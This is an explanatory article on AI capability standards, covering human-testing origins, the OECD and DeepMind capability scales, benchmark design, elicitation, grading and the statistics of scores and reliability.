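# Capability Standards: Specifying and Assessing AI Competence Before Deployment

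## What a capability standard is

A capability standard is a stated level of competence or danger for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, together with the tests and the rule used to decide whether a particular system has reached it. Such standards are needed because a developer, or a regulator with a say over release, has to judge a newly trained system before anyone has used it at scale. Complaints, accident reports and usage records come later, when the system may already have millions of users. Until then, developers and regulators can only infer from tests how the system will behave in use.

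A standard has three parts: a level descriptor, a benchmark and an outside assessment. A level descriptor is a general description of what performance at one level of a scale looks like, whatever the test. The OECD and Google DeepMind have both published such scales for AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An outside assessment is a test that a body other than the developer designs or runs. Without a benchmark, anyone can claim to have reached a level, and a score of 83 percent means little unless it is tied to a descriptor. Outside assessment matters because a developer that writes the description, builds the test and marks its own system has many opportunities to be lenient.

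Human qualifications often divide the work of specifying, teaching and testing a skill between different people. For a driving licence, a public authority writes down what a safe driver does, an instructor teaches it, and an examiner who did not give the lessons tests it. The examiner has no stake in the result. Because the description is separate from any one test, the authority can change the test route without changing what a licence means. AI development mostly lacks this division. The developer trains the system and runs the first tests, and the training data may contain the test questions.

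### Origins in human testing

During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking them against earlier trainees, as was usual then. Ranking works well for filling a limited number of places. After the war, Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through small steps and must get each one right before moving on. Students learned so well that nearly all of them scored near the top, which made ranking them pointless. In 1963 he proposed interpreting a score against a described body of skill or knowledge instead. W. James Popham, who helped spread this approach, recounts its history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for ASCD, an association of American educators. He gives the example of a spelling test that samples 250 hard words. Under Glaser's approach, a score of 90 percent means that the student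 can spell about 90 percent of the 250. If students are ranked instead, the same score could fall at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on who else took the test. A leaderboard ranks AI models against each other in the same way, so the top model may still be unfit for use in a hospital.

Glaser's article also caused confusion. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found two ideas in it, an absolute standard and a detailed specification of behaviour, and later writers stressed whichever they preferred. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, thought Glaser had meant a continuum of competence and other people had turned the "criterion" into a pass mark. Glass thought testers could set pass marks only arbitrarily. On one American reading test, 56 percent of second-graders could pick out the word "firm" and 88 percent the word "girl", though both items tested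 the same narrow skill. A rule such as "eight out of ten correct" can therefore be much harder or easier to meet depending on which items the tester happened to write.

That objection is damaging to any AI standard that sets a pass percentage before anyone has settled the test items. It has less force if testers have checked the pass mark against what later happened to those who scored just above and just below it, but nobody has this evidence before a release.

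The Harvard psychologist McClelland (1973), in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, argued that test items should be samples of the job. At the time, applicants to the police in Boston sat a three-hour intelligence test that included words like "quell" and "pyromaniac". McClelland proposed following police officers around, listing what they do and drawing the test from that list, adding what the law requires of them even where practice falls short, such as not discriminating. McClelland's wider claims are more doubtful. Barrett and Depinet (1991), in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence*, re-examined five of them, including the claim that aptitude tests do not predict success at work, and McClelland's own article cites a review of fifty years of research in which intelligence tests correlated 0.23 with proficiency across all types of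 jobs. The advice to sample the job does not depend on these claims. Its main weakness, which McClelland recognized, is that it can require a great many tests. One project had listed more than fifty separate skills for an apprentice woodworker and still had no simple measure of whether a service-station attendant was pleasant to customers.

A general-purpose AI system has no single job in which testers can observe its performance, so they test for broad qualities such as reasoning, which they cannot observe directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) popularized the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, arguing that testers need evidence of construct validity whenever they accept no single outcome or pool of items as a full definition of the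 quality. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Further findings support the anxiety interpretation if the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and is unrelated to career aims.

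Four decades later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, so a test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Messick named two ways scores can mislead. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can reflect something outside the construct, as when a history exam demands so much reading that it penalises poor readers, or when a candidate already knows the passage in a comprehension test. The second problem also arises when an AI system has encountered the exam questions in training.

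Too narrow a test is a worse problem for AI than for people. Elliott explains in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume, that every test samples a few abilities and takes others for granted, and that a machine may lack abilities an examiner can safely assume in a person, such as common sense. A medical licensing exam, for example, doesn't test many of the things that any human candidate can do.

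### Capability, propensity and relational quality

Suppose a health service wants to offer patients an AI medical assistant that they can consult from home. The assistant could be good in three different ways.

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task under suitable conditions. A medical AI assistant can diagnose, for example, if it names the right illness when given a clear history and the right test results. A propensity is what a system tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. When the evidence is thin, the assistant could give its best guess in a confident tone or tell the patient that it is unsure, and if it mostly does the latter, it has a propensity to admit doubt. Some researchers have begun to model propensities mathematically. A relational quality belongs to a system together with its users, other systems or institutions. The assistant's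 users may end up better off, for example, going to a doctor when they need one and staying at home when they don't.

Evidence for one of these qualities is poor evidence for the others. An assistant that diagnoses very well may bluff whenever it is stuck. An honest assistant may do no good because patients skip its warnings or never mention the symptom that would have settled the diagnosis. McClelland illustrated the gap between capability and propensity by observing that how much beer a person can drink has little to do with how much that person does drink. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give an example of a relational quality. A model might be unable to write malicious software by itself, while inexperienced programmers can write it with the model's help.

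### When a model has a capability

The phrase "under suitable conditions" is hard to apply because a model's results vary widely with the wording of the prompt and the settings. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, it is unclear whether it can do the task.

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if and only if there is at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on) under which, across many queries, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They say a model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that it was doing the task, and they don't use the word to claim that the model has a will or a mind.

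A tester can check whether a model is trying to do a task by making both relevant and irrelevant changes to the input. Only the relevant changes should alter the output. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it is still 57 if the user swaps 23 for 24, so the model was not adding. The same reasoning has exposed this problem in real models. BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as counting shared words. Its results dropped on examples built to defeat those rules. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

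The full procedure is to run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and check whether it reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions. On this account, training a model to refuse requests for hate speech changes how often it tries to produce hate speech. The model usually still can, and a clever prompt will get it to do so. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting the "propensity to try" as a separate figure.

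The account has weaknesses, several of which its authors point out. If training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task, so testers have almost no irrelevant details to vary. Testers could also excuse every failure by throwing it out as a case of not trying. The authors ask testers to decide in advance how to check whether the model tried, and warn against drawing conclusions from the few outputs left after most have been thrown out.

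There are simpler definitions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as whatever a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and infers nothing about inner intent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. Both definitions are easier to apply, and a test report that follows either one makes clear what the testers measured. But Harding and Sharadin's notion is closer to what someone deciding on a release needs to know, because users will not keep to the evaluation protocol.

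### The model and the system around it

So far this section has used "model" and "system" interchangeably. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. The surrounding system includes the instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the tools that the model can call. The line between model and system is partly a convention, and they suggest counting anything that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model.

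The verdict depends on whether the standard covers the model or the whole system. If a company puts a perfect filter on a model that can write hate speech, the system cannot produce it, though the model still can. If the company later removes the filter, a certificate for the old system no longer applies. Adding components can also make a system more capable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may support effective action once someone combines them in a suitable workflow, and that a strong score in reasoning does not establish that a system can plan or use tools. The medical assistant might consist of a model, a search tool for patient records and a filter on advice about doses, and it could fail because of any of these or the way they fit together. Elliott therefore wants tests of separate abilities as well as whole tasks. Germany's vocational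 system, for example, tests manufacturing technicians on a whole task in an examination lasting several hours, in which candidates build a working module from technical drawings and discuss the work aloud.

### Competence to have and danger to lack

Some standards specify a competence that a system must have, and others specify a dangerous capability that it must lack. For example, an AI medical assistant should be able to recognise a stroke but not to talk somebody through making a pathogen.

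*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present, or robustly present. A standard of competence requires the capability to be robustly present under real conditions, such as when patients misspell words or only half remember their symptoms, so success with one expert prompt is not enough. At its strictest, a standard of danger requires the capability to be completely absent. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful capabilities, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

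It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. On the conditional account, a model lacks a capability only if no set of background conditions brings it out, and testers can try only some of them. A failed attempt may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that nobody found the right prompt. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and computing budget until a test shows what a system can do. A developer will fix poor elicitation under a standard that tests for competence, because it makes the product look bad, but has less incentive to fix it under a standard that tests for danger, where it makes the product look safe.

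## Describing competence in general levels

Standards of competence and standards of danger both begin with a description of the level, because few people can interpret a bare benchmark score. OpenAI's o1 model, released in preview in late 2024, scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) asks whether that score means AI is ready for use throughout the economy, and answers that nobody really knows. Policymakers would rather know whether AI can manage a rowdy classroom, lay a roof tile or negotiate a contract.

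Two organisations have tried to describe AI competence in general terms, without depending on one test. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that has tested 15-year-olds in its PISA surveys for 25 years, describes levels of ability in words. Google DeepMind proposes to measure how an AI system would rank against a sample of people.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators as a beta version in June 2025 and a technical report in November. The work took five years, and the OECD credits more than fifty experts. Three of the nine scales concern the physical world: robotic intelligence, vision, and manipulation (handling objects). The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition (the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning) and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The technical report also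 contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes AI by its abilities, whereas labour economists usually study its effects task by task. It uses abilities because there are few basic ones, while a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, most of which draw on several abilities. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

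Each scale has five levels, which differ in kind as well as degree. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages in a search. Level 5 covers everything that people can do with the ability. The experts chose several dimensions along which tasks get harder for AI, then used them to describe each level and listed typical tasks for it.

The OECD divides social interaction into seven dimensions. Three concern the setting: whether the system has a body, what it remembers of earlier encounters, and whether it has an identity of its own. The other four are skills: communicating, handling emotion, perceiving other people, and solving social problems. The levels are as follows, with the OECD's wording in quotation marks.

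| Level | Description | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Simple, rigid social behaviours", scripted replies and a memory that never changes | Detecting that somebody is present |
| 2 | Simple movements to express emotion; the system "recalls events and adapts slightly based on experience" and detects emotion from tone and context | Recognising individuals; applying past experience to a recurring problem |
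| 3 | The system "interprets body language", infers what people intend and has a "consistent yet evolving personality" | Taking turns at a road junction; managing simple group dynamics |
| 4 | The system "maintains a clear role in groups", copes with ambiguity and understands how strongly people feel | Attracting a waiter's attention; noticing that a student has lost interest; deciding when to interrupt a group |
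| 5 | The system "seamlessly integrates into any social environment", with unlimited social memory and deep emotional understanding | Describing a scene from another person's perspective; learning new social norms |

The experts placed both GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, and AIBO, Sony's social robot, at level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and basic perception, but it is worse than a language model at solving social problems. A health service that knew only that a product had reached level 2 could not tell which set of strengths it was buying.

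### How the experts rated the systems of 2024

To rate AI on a scale, the experts looked for the highest level at which it performed robustly and reliably. They had much better evidence for some abilities than for others. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly well, and placed each on the scale. Half were at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also divided vision into 32 component abilities and collected judgements on each from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. Both exercises suggested that level 3 was the highest level at which AI vision performed robustly.

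Other scales rest on less evidence. The metacognition experts tried their scale on three existing benchmarks. The experts on knowledge, learning and memory worked from the design of AI systems, asking what kinds of information each system could store, retrieve and learn. No comprehensive benchmark of creativity existed, so the creativity scale relies on examples of current systems' output.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates four abilities at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and the other five at level 2. The experts settled these ratings in November 2024, when they had seen only early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They judged the o1 preview still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. Models have improved greatly since then, so the ratings no longer describe current AI.

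The OECD planned the first update to its indicators for the beginning of 2026. By June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had no new ratings, but the OECD had announced there that it would also use the indicators to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations and combines the differences into an index, which becomes outdated if the ratings are not updated. The differences are smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for work that needs contextual judgement, an understanding of other people and responsibility.

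The scales are also hard to turn into a capability standard because the ratings describe the state of the art across all kinds of AI, not individual products. Problem solving was rated at level 2 because of symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules and are superhuman at narrow jobs such as logistics planning. *From PISA to AI* rated language models one level lower. A developer could use the descriptors for its own system, but it would have to supply the tests and the pass rule itself.

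### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's scheme grew out of Levels of AGI, which the company published in 2023. Levels of AGI set out stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. The stages took account of how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. At the superhuman stage, a system "outperforms 100% of humans". Levels of AGI left open how to measure a system's distance from human abilities.

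*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing competence by dividing intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, generation (producing text, speech or actions) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these to work together. Each faculty concerns what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so.

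The procedure has three steps. In the first, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the answers cannot leak into training data, and an independent third party audits the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may do unusually well or badly with one format. They should also vary in difficulty, because some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI.

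Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to cover a wide range of human ability, but they limit the sample by age and education because real-world work also calls for knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and develop fully only as adults.

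Finally, the testers calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentages. A system that falls below the median person on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, while one that beats the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, so the scheme was still a proposal when it appeared.

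One obstacle was a shortage of good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Tools are another difficulty. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and because users will get the whole system. But a system that can search the web may answer questions about history without remembering any. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well people and machines search and leaves memory untested.

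The two organisations also disagree about whether creativity belongs on the list. The OECD has a scale for it, but Burnell and colleagues don't include it as a separate faculty, because judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field, and because producing something new and good may just be part of behaving intelligently. They cover some of its components elsewhere, such as flexible thinking under executive functions.

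### Whether two raters would agree

A descriptor can outlast any particular test. Researchers often make a language benchmark harder once systems do well on it. With a descriptor, they can assign the harder version to a higher level and leave the description unchanged. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, so a scale tied to them should stay informative until AI surpasses the full human range.

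The drawback of general levels is that they are vague. On the social interaction scale, level 3 includes "basic emotional exchanges" and level 4 includes an understanding of "emotional intensity". Two competent raters could easily disagree about which of these a chatbot had shown.

The OECD's chapters differ on what AI must do to reach a given level. In one, it must be able to simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level, while in another it need only have most aspects, consistently and reliably. The OECD experts found that language models had most of what level 3 requires for language, but that they made things up, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. The stricter rule would have lowered their language rating from level 3 to level 2. The chapters also differ on metacognition, where the overview puts the best language models at level 2 and the chapter with the full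 scale puts them at levels 2 to 3.

The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. The experts on knowledge, learning and memory expected AI to overcome it only at level 5, whereas the metacognition experts put the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says that it may need to harmonise the scales. It also expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings, invites them to say so and plans a regular survey of experts. A survey would show how widely opinions differ, but to find out whether the descriptors are clear enough, the OECD would need to have several experts rate the same system separately and publish how often they agreed.

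DeepMind's percentages avoid this kind of disagreement, since two people who run the same tests should get similar numbers. But somebody must first judge which tasks count as "attention" and how to combine them into one score. Burnell and colleagues say that testers should report how uncertain each score is, because tasks may be poor or fail to isolate the faculty, and because AI systems can give wildly different results when they repeat the same task.

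### Which people, and whose difficulty

Both schemes compare AI with people, so the result depends on which people they use. On the OECD's creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population, and level 5 requires achievements such as writing an international bestseller. But on the vision scale, level 5 means seeing as well as an ordinary person. The OECD notes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and lists this as a limitation of the beta version.

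DeepMind's choice of sample matters in the same way. Suppose a third of a country's adults did not finish upper secondary school, and a system outperforms all of them on some faculty. If it also outperforms half of DeepMind's sample, which excludes those adults, it outperforms two thirds of all adults. A press release could accurately report either figure.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that most claims of "human-level" AI have this problem. On one set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70 percent and leading models had reached 85 to 88 percent, but the same models may do worse than people on more realistic tasks. The people sampled are often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students.

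Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population as the reference. If a share *p* of all people could answer an item correctly, its level is −log_B(*p*), where B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and an item that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they take results from existing tests, including PISA, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the estimates hold for people unlike anyone in the sample, such as adults who never went to school.

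The highest levels are the hardest to define and measure. The OECD criticises DeepMind's phrase "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and difficult to measure in practice. The highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe in the 2026 framework is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, and they warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on about ten people's scores.

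A deeper worry is that tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for machines. If so, a system could pass level 4 and fail level 2, and its position on the scale would mean little. Romero and colleagues reply that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same items, if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, success falls smoothly as difficulty rises. Success on software tasks also falls as the time a human professional needs increases.

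This reply works for averages within one kind of task but is less convincing across different kinds. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that language models have far more factual knowledge than any person, yet AI systems still have trouble perceiving and acting in cluttered everyday surroundings, something people do easily.

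The OECD avoids part of the problem by ordering its levels by difficulty for AI, with what AI can already do at the bottom and what it cannot yet do at the top. But the order of the upper levels is then a forecast, and AI may acquire those abilities in a different order. This ordering is also why every ability was rated at level 2 or 3, as the OECD explains. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore does not mean that AI has covered 60 percent of the distance to human ability.

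### Uneven systems

Elliott warns that a machine may lack abilities an examiner takes for granted in a person, and the warning applies to employers too. Prunty and colleagues observe that hiring focuses on how candidates differ, because almost every adult can follow a conversation or remember an instruction.

The OECD and DeepMind both report nine or ten scores, which is better than reporting one, but each score can still combine uneven abilities. GPT-4o and AIBO shared a level on one OECD scale. On problem solving, the experts placed language models at level 3 for handling everyday language but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. DeepMind's percentages can hide similar unevenness. If testers average the tasks within a faculty, a system that remembers facts superbly could get a respectable memory score even if it forgets what the user told it an hour ago, which would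 be a serious fault in a medical assistant.

Finer scales help, and Prunty and colleagues use 18 abilities instead of nine or ten. They argue that a weaker system that fails in a clear pattern is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because an organisation can keep the weaker system away from the tasks it fails. On this view, a profile is useful mainly for predicting where a system will fail. Even so, they present theirs as a way to choose what to pilot, much as an aptitude assessment can shortlist job candidates but does not replace a probationary period.

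Burnell and colleagues also state that cognitive benchmarking "is not a substitute for applied, end-to-end evaluations". A developer planning to deploy a system in a particular setting must also test it on the work it will do there. A low score for attention might explain why a medical assistant overlooks a symptom in the middle of a long message, but to find out how often this happens, the developer has to test the assistant on messages written by patients. Burnell and colleagues expect weak planning to cause trouble in long tasks and weak social understanding to cause trouble with people, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links.

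## Turning a description into a benchmark and a score

To test a medical assistant on patients' own messages, a developer has to turn a phrase such as "recognises when a patient needs urgent care" into questions, accepted answers and a number. Two public guides explain how. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. That guide builds on the NIST document, which was still an initial public draft in July. NIST does not appear to have issued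 a final version since.

Both guides are about what a model can do by itself. Neither explains how to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a system than without it. NIST opened a separate draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.

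### Construct, items and protocol

An evaluator starts with the purpose of the test, because choosing between two products requires a different test from checking whether one product is dangerous. The evaluator then defines the construct, which is the ability to be measured. The Network asks evaluators to define it precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately. For example, "Recognises, from a patient's written account, symptoms that need emergency treatment" leaves out photographs and telephone calls. The health service also wants correct advice, and an assistant could recognise a stroke but still tell the patient to see a doctor on Monday, so recognition and advice need separate scores.

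The evaluator then needs test items. The Network's guide assumes that evaluators will use existing benchmarks. In August, NIST published another draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Someone choosing an existing benchmark should read its items where possible and record whether they measure the construct directly, measure something related to it, or merely predict the outcome of interest. Medical licensing exam questions, for example, measure something related to recognising emergencies, but they are tidy paragraphs written by doctors, unlike the messages that frightened patients write.

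Automatic marking can distort the choice of items. The Network warns that a decision to automate favours items a machine can easily score. For example, software can instantly mark a choice between four diagnoses, but anyone diagnosing a real patient has to work without a list that includes the right answer.

The protocol specifies which test items to use, how to word the prompts, which settings to run the model with and how to score the output. The Network wants every system's answers graded in the same way, but it is more flexible about how the systems produce them. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If the health service will put the same instructions into whichever product it buys, the evaluator should use those instructions for every product. To find out what each model can do at its best, the evaluator needs a prompt suited to each one.

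### Elicitation, and what a failure means

Finding such a prompt is part of elicitation, which the Network treats as a series of experiments. The evaluator changes the wording, answer format or amount of reasoning the model does before answering, and records each change and its effect.

Tuning the prompt on the same items that produce the published score can inflate that score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each giving the model an 80 percent chance of answering any item correctly. On a test of 200 items, the highest-scoring of the ten will typically reach about 84 percent by chance. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about four points. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

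Its remedy is to divide the items into three non-overlapping sets. An exploratory set of two to five items lets the evaluator see how the model behaves. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings. The remaining 20 to 30 percent form the evaluation set. The evaluator does not look at this set until tuning is over, and the reported score comes from it alone. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the tuning set can be a much smaller fraction of a very large benchmark.

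Even after careful elicitation, a model may fail an item despite having the ability being tested. It may have misread the instructions, refused because of a safeguard, or given the right answer in a form that the marking software did not recognise. The company serving the model may also have caused the failure. Providers can run the same model with different limits on input length, or store its internal numbers less precisely to save money, and some configure it wrongly. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

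A model can also fail an item repeatedly by chance. If it fails five times out of five, its true success rate on that item could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 20 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as 14 percent. This hardly matters for a standard of competence, because a medical assistant that fails 20 times in a row is not good enough whatever the reason. But a 14 percent success rate may be far too high for a standard of danger, and these figures apply only to the prompt the evaluator tried.

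### Running and grading

The Network advises starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for the full test. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings, because nobody can reproduce the result without them. They should also read some transcripts, especially of failures, because a mean score does not show, for example, that a model lost ten points by refusing harmless questions about drug doses.

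Models also give different answers to the same question at different times. This happens even when the evaluator sets the "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. One reason is how providers batch requests. Running each item several times shows how much the answers vary.

A simple program can grade an item that has one short correct answer. For open-ended items, such as advice to a patient, evaluators often use another language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain at each scoring level. The judge makes mistakes. If it rejects one right answer in 20 and accepts one wrong answer in ten, a system whose true accuracy is 80 percent scores 78 percent, and one whose true accuracy is 40 percent scores 44 percent. These errors shrink the difference between the two systems from 40 points to 34. To detect such errors, evaluators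 need people to mark a representative sample of the same answers, and the Network asks for this whenever scoring is automatic.

### How uncertain a score is

Suppose the medical assistant answers 160 of 200 items correctly, a score of 80 percent. If the items are a random sample of the questions the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items. Here that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/200, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. An interval calculated this way will contain the true figure in about 95 tests out of 100.

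Halving the interval takes four times as many items. After the three-way split, a 200-item benchmark has only 40 to 60 items in its evaluation set, and the interval around a score of 80 percent widens to between 10 and 12 points either way. To get back to 5.5 points, the evaluator would need roughly 670 to 1,000 items in total.

If a standard requires 80 percent and a system's true accuracy is exactly 80 percent, the system will pass about half the time, and a developer who can repeat the test will eventually pass. The standard therefore has to specify whether only the score must reach the pass mark or the whole confidence interval must. Requiring the whole interval is stricter. On a 200-item test, a system would need to score about 85.5 percent for its whole interval to be above 80 percent. This rule also gives developers a reason to use a longer test, which narrows the interval.

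### These items, and items like them

The calculation above depends on what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential items similar to them.

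Suppose the assistant always gets the same 160 items right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent with no uncertainty, because running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points either way, because a different set of 200 items might include more or fewer that it cannot do. Running each item many times gives a precise figure for benchmark accuracy but helps less with generalized accuracy. In this example it does not help at all, because there are still only 200 items.

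Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, says the simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider class of questions. A developer may then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the test, although the evidence is too weak to show that it would win on similar questions.

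The report also uses a generalized linear mixed model, a more elaborate method related to item response theory. It jointly estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. When its assumptions fit the data, it gives similar scores with narrower intervals. It can also help identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI systems. Either different questions are hard for people and AI systems, or the labels were wrong, and the study's results cannot show which explanation is correct.

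Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Better statistics cannot remove this limit, because benchmark questions are not a random sample of the questions users will ask. If a health service builds its test from exam papers, a narrow interval means a precise estimate of the assistant's accuracy on similar exam questions, but not on users' questions.

### What counts as a success

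When a system attempts each item several times, evaluators have to decide how to combine the attempts, and their choice can change the result more than any difference between models. For example, two systems can both average 90 percent in different ways. System A has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, while System B always answers the same 90 percent of questions correctly and always fails the rest.

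| Rule, with five tries at each question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tries | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once | 99.999% | 90% |
| Right in at least three tries | 99.1% | 90% |
| Right every time | 59% | 90% |

System A fails all five tries once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵) and gets all five right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in five tries pass@5, and the chance of succeeding on all five pass^5.

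The "at least once" rule suits a standard for dangerous capabilities when a malicious user can keep asking until something works. It also suits tasks with easily checked answers, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The "every time" rule suits jobs where a system repeats the same work unsupervised and each mistake does serious harm.

If each patient asks one question, both systems fail one patient in ten. System B is still the better choice for a health service. Testers can find out which symptoms it gets wrong, so the service can send patients with those symptoms to a nurse, but nobody can predict which patients System A will fail.

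In the NIST data, for example, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks but had different weaknesses on them. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their results varied more from one question to another. On the arguments, they more often answered the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

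### Reliability as a separate objective

Researchers at Princeton University think that evaluators should measure such differences as a matter of course. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they asked NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right alongside capability. They divide it into four parts:

- consistency, or whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
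- robustness, or how well it copes when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how bad the consequences are when it does fail.

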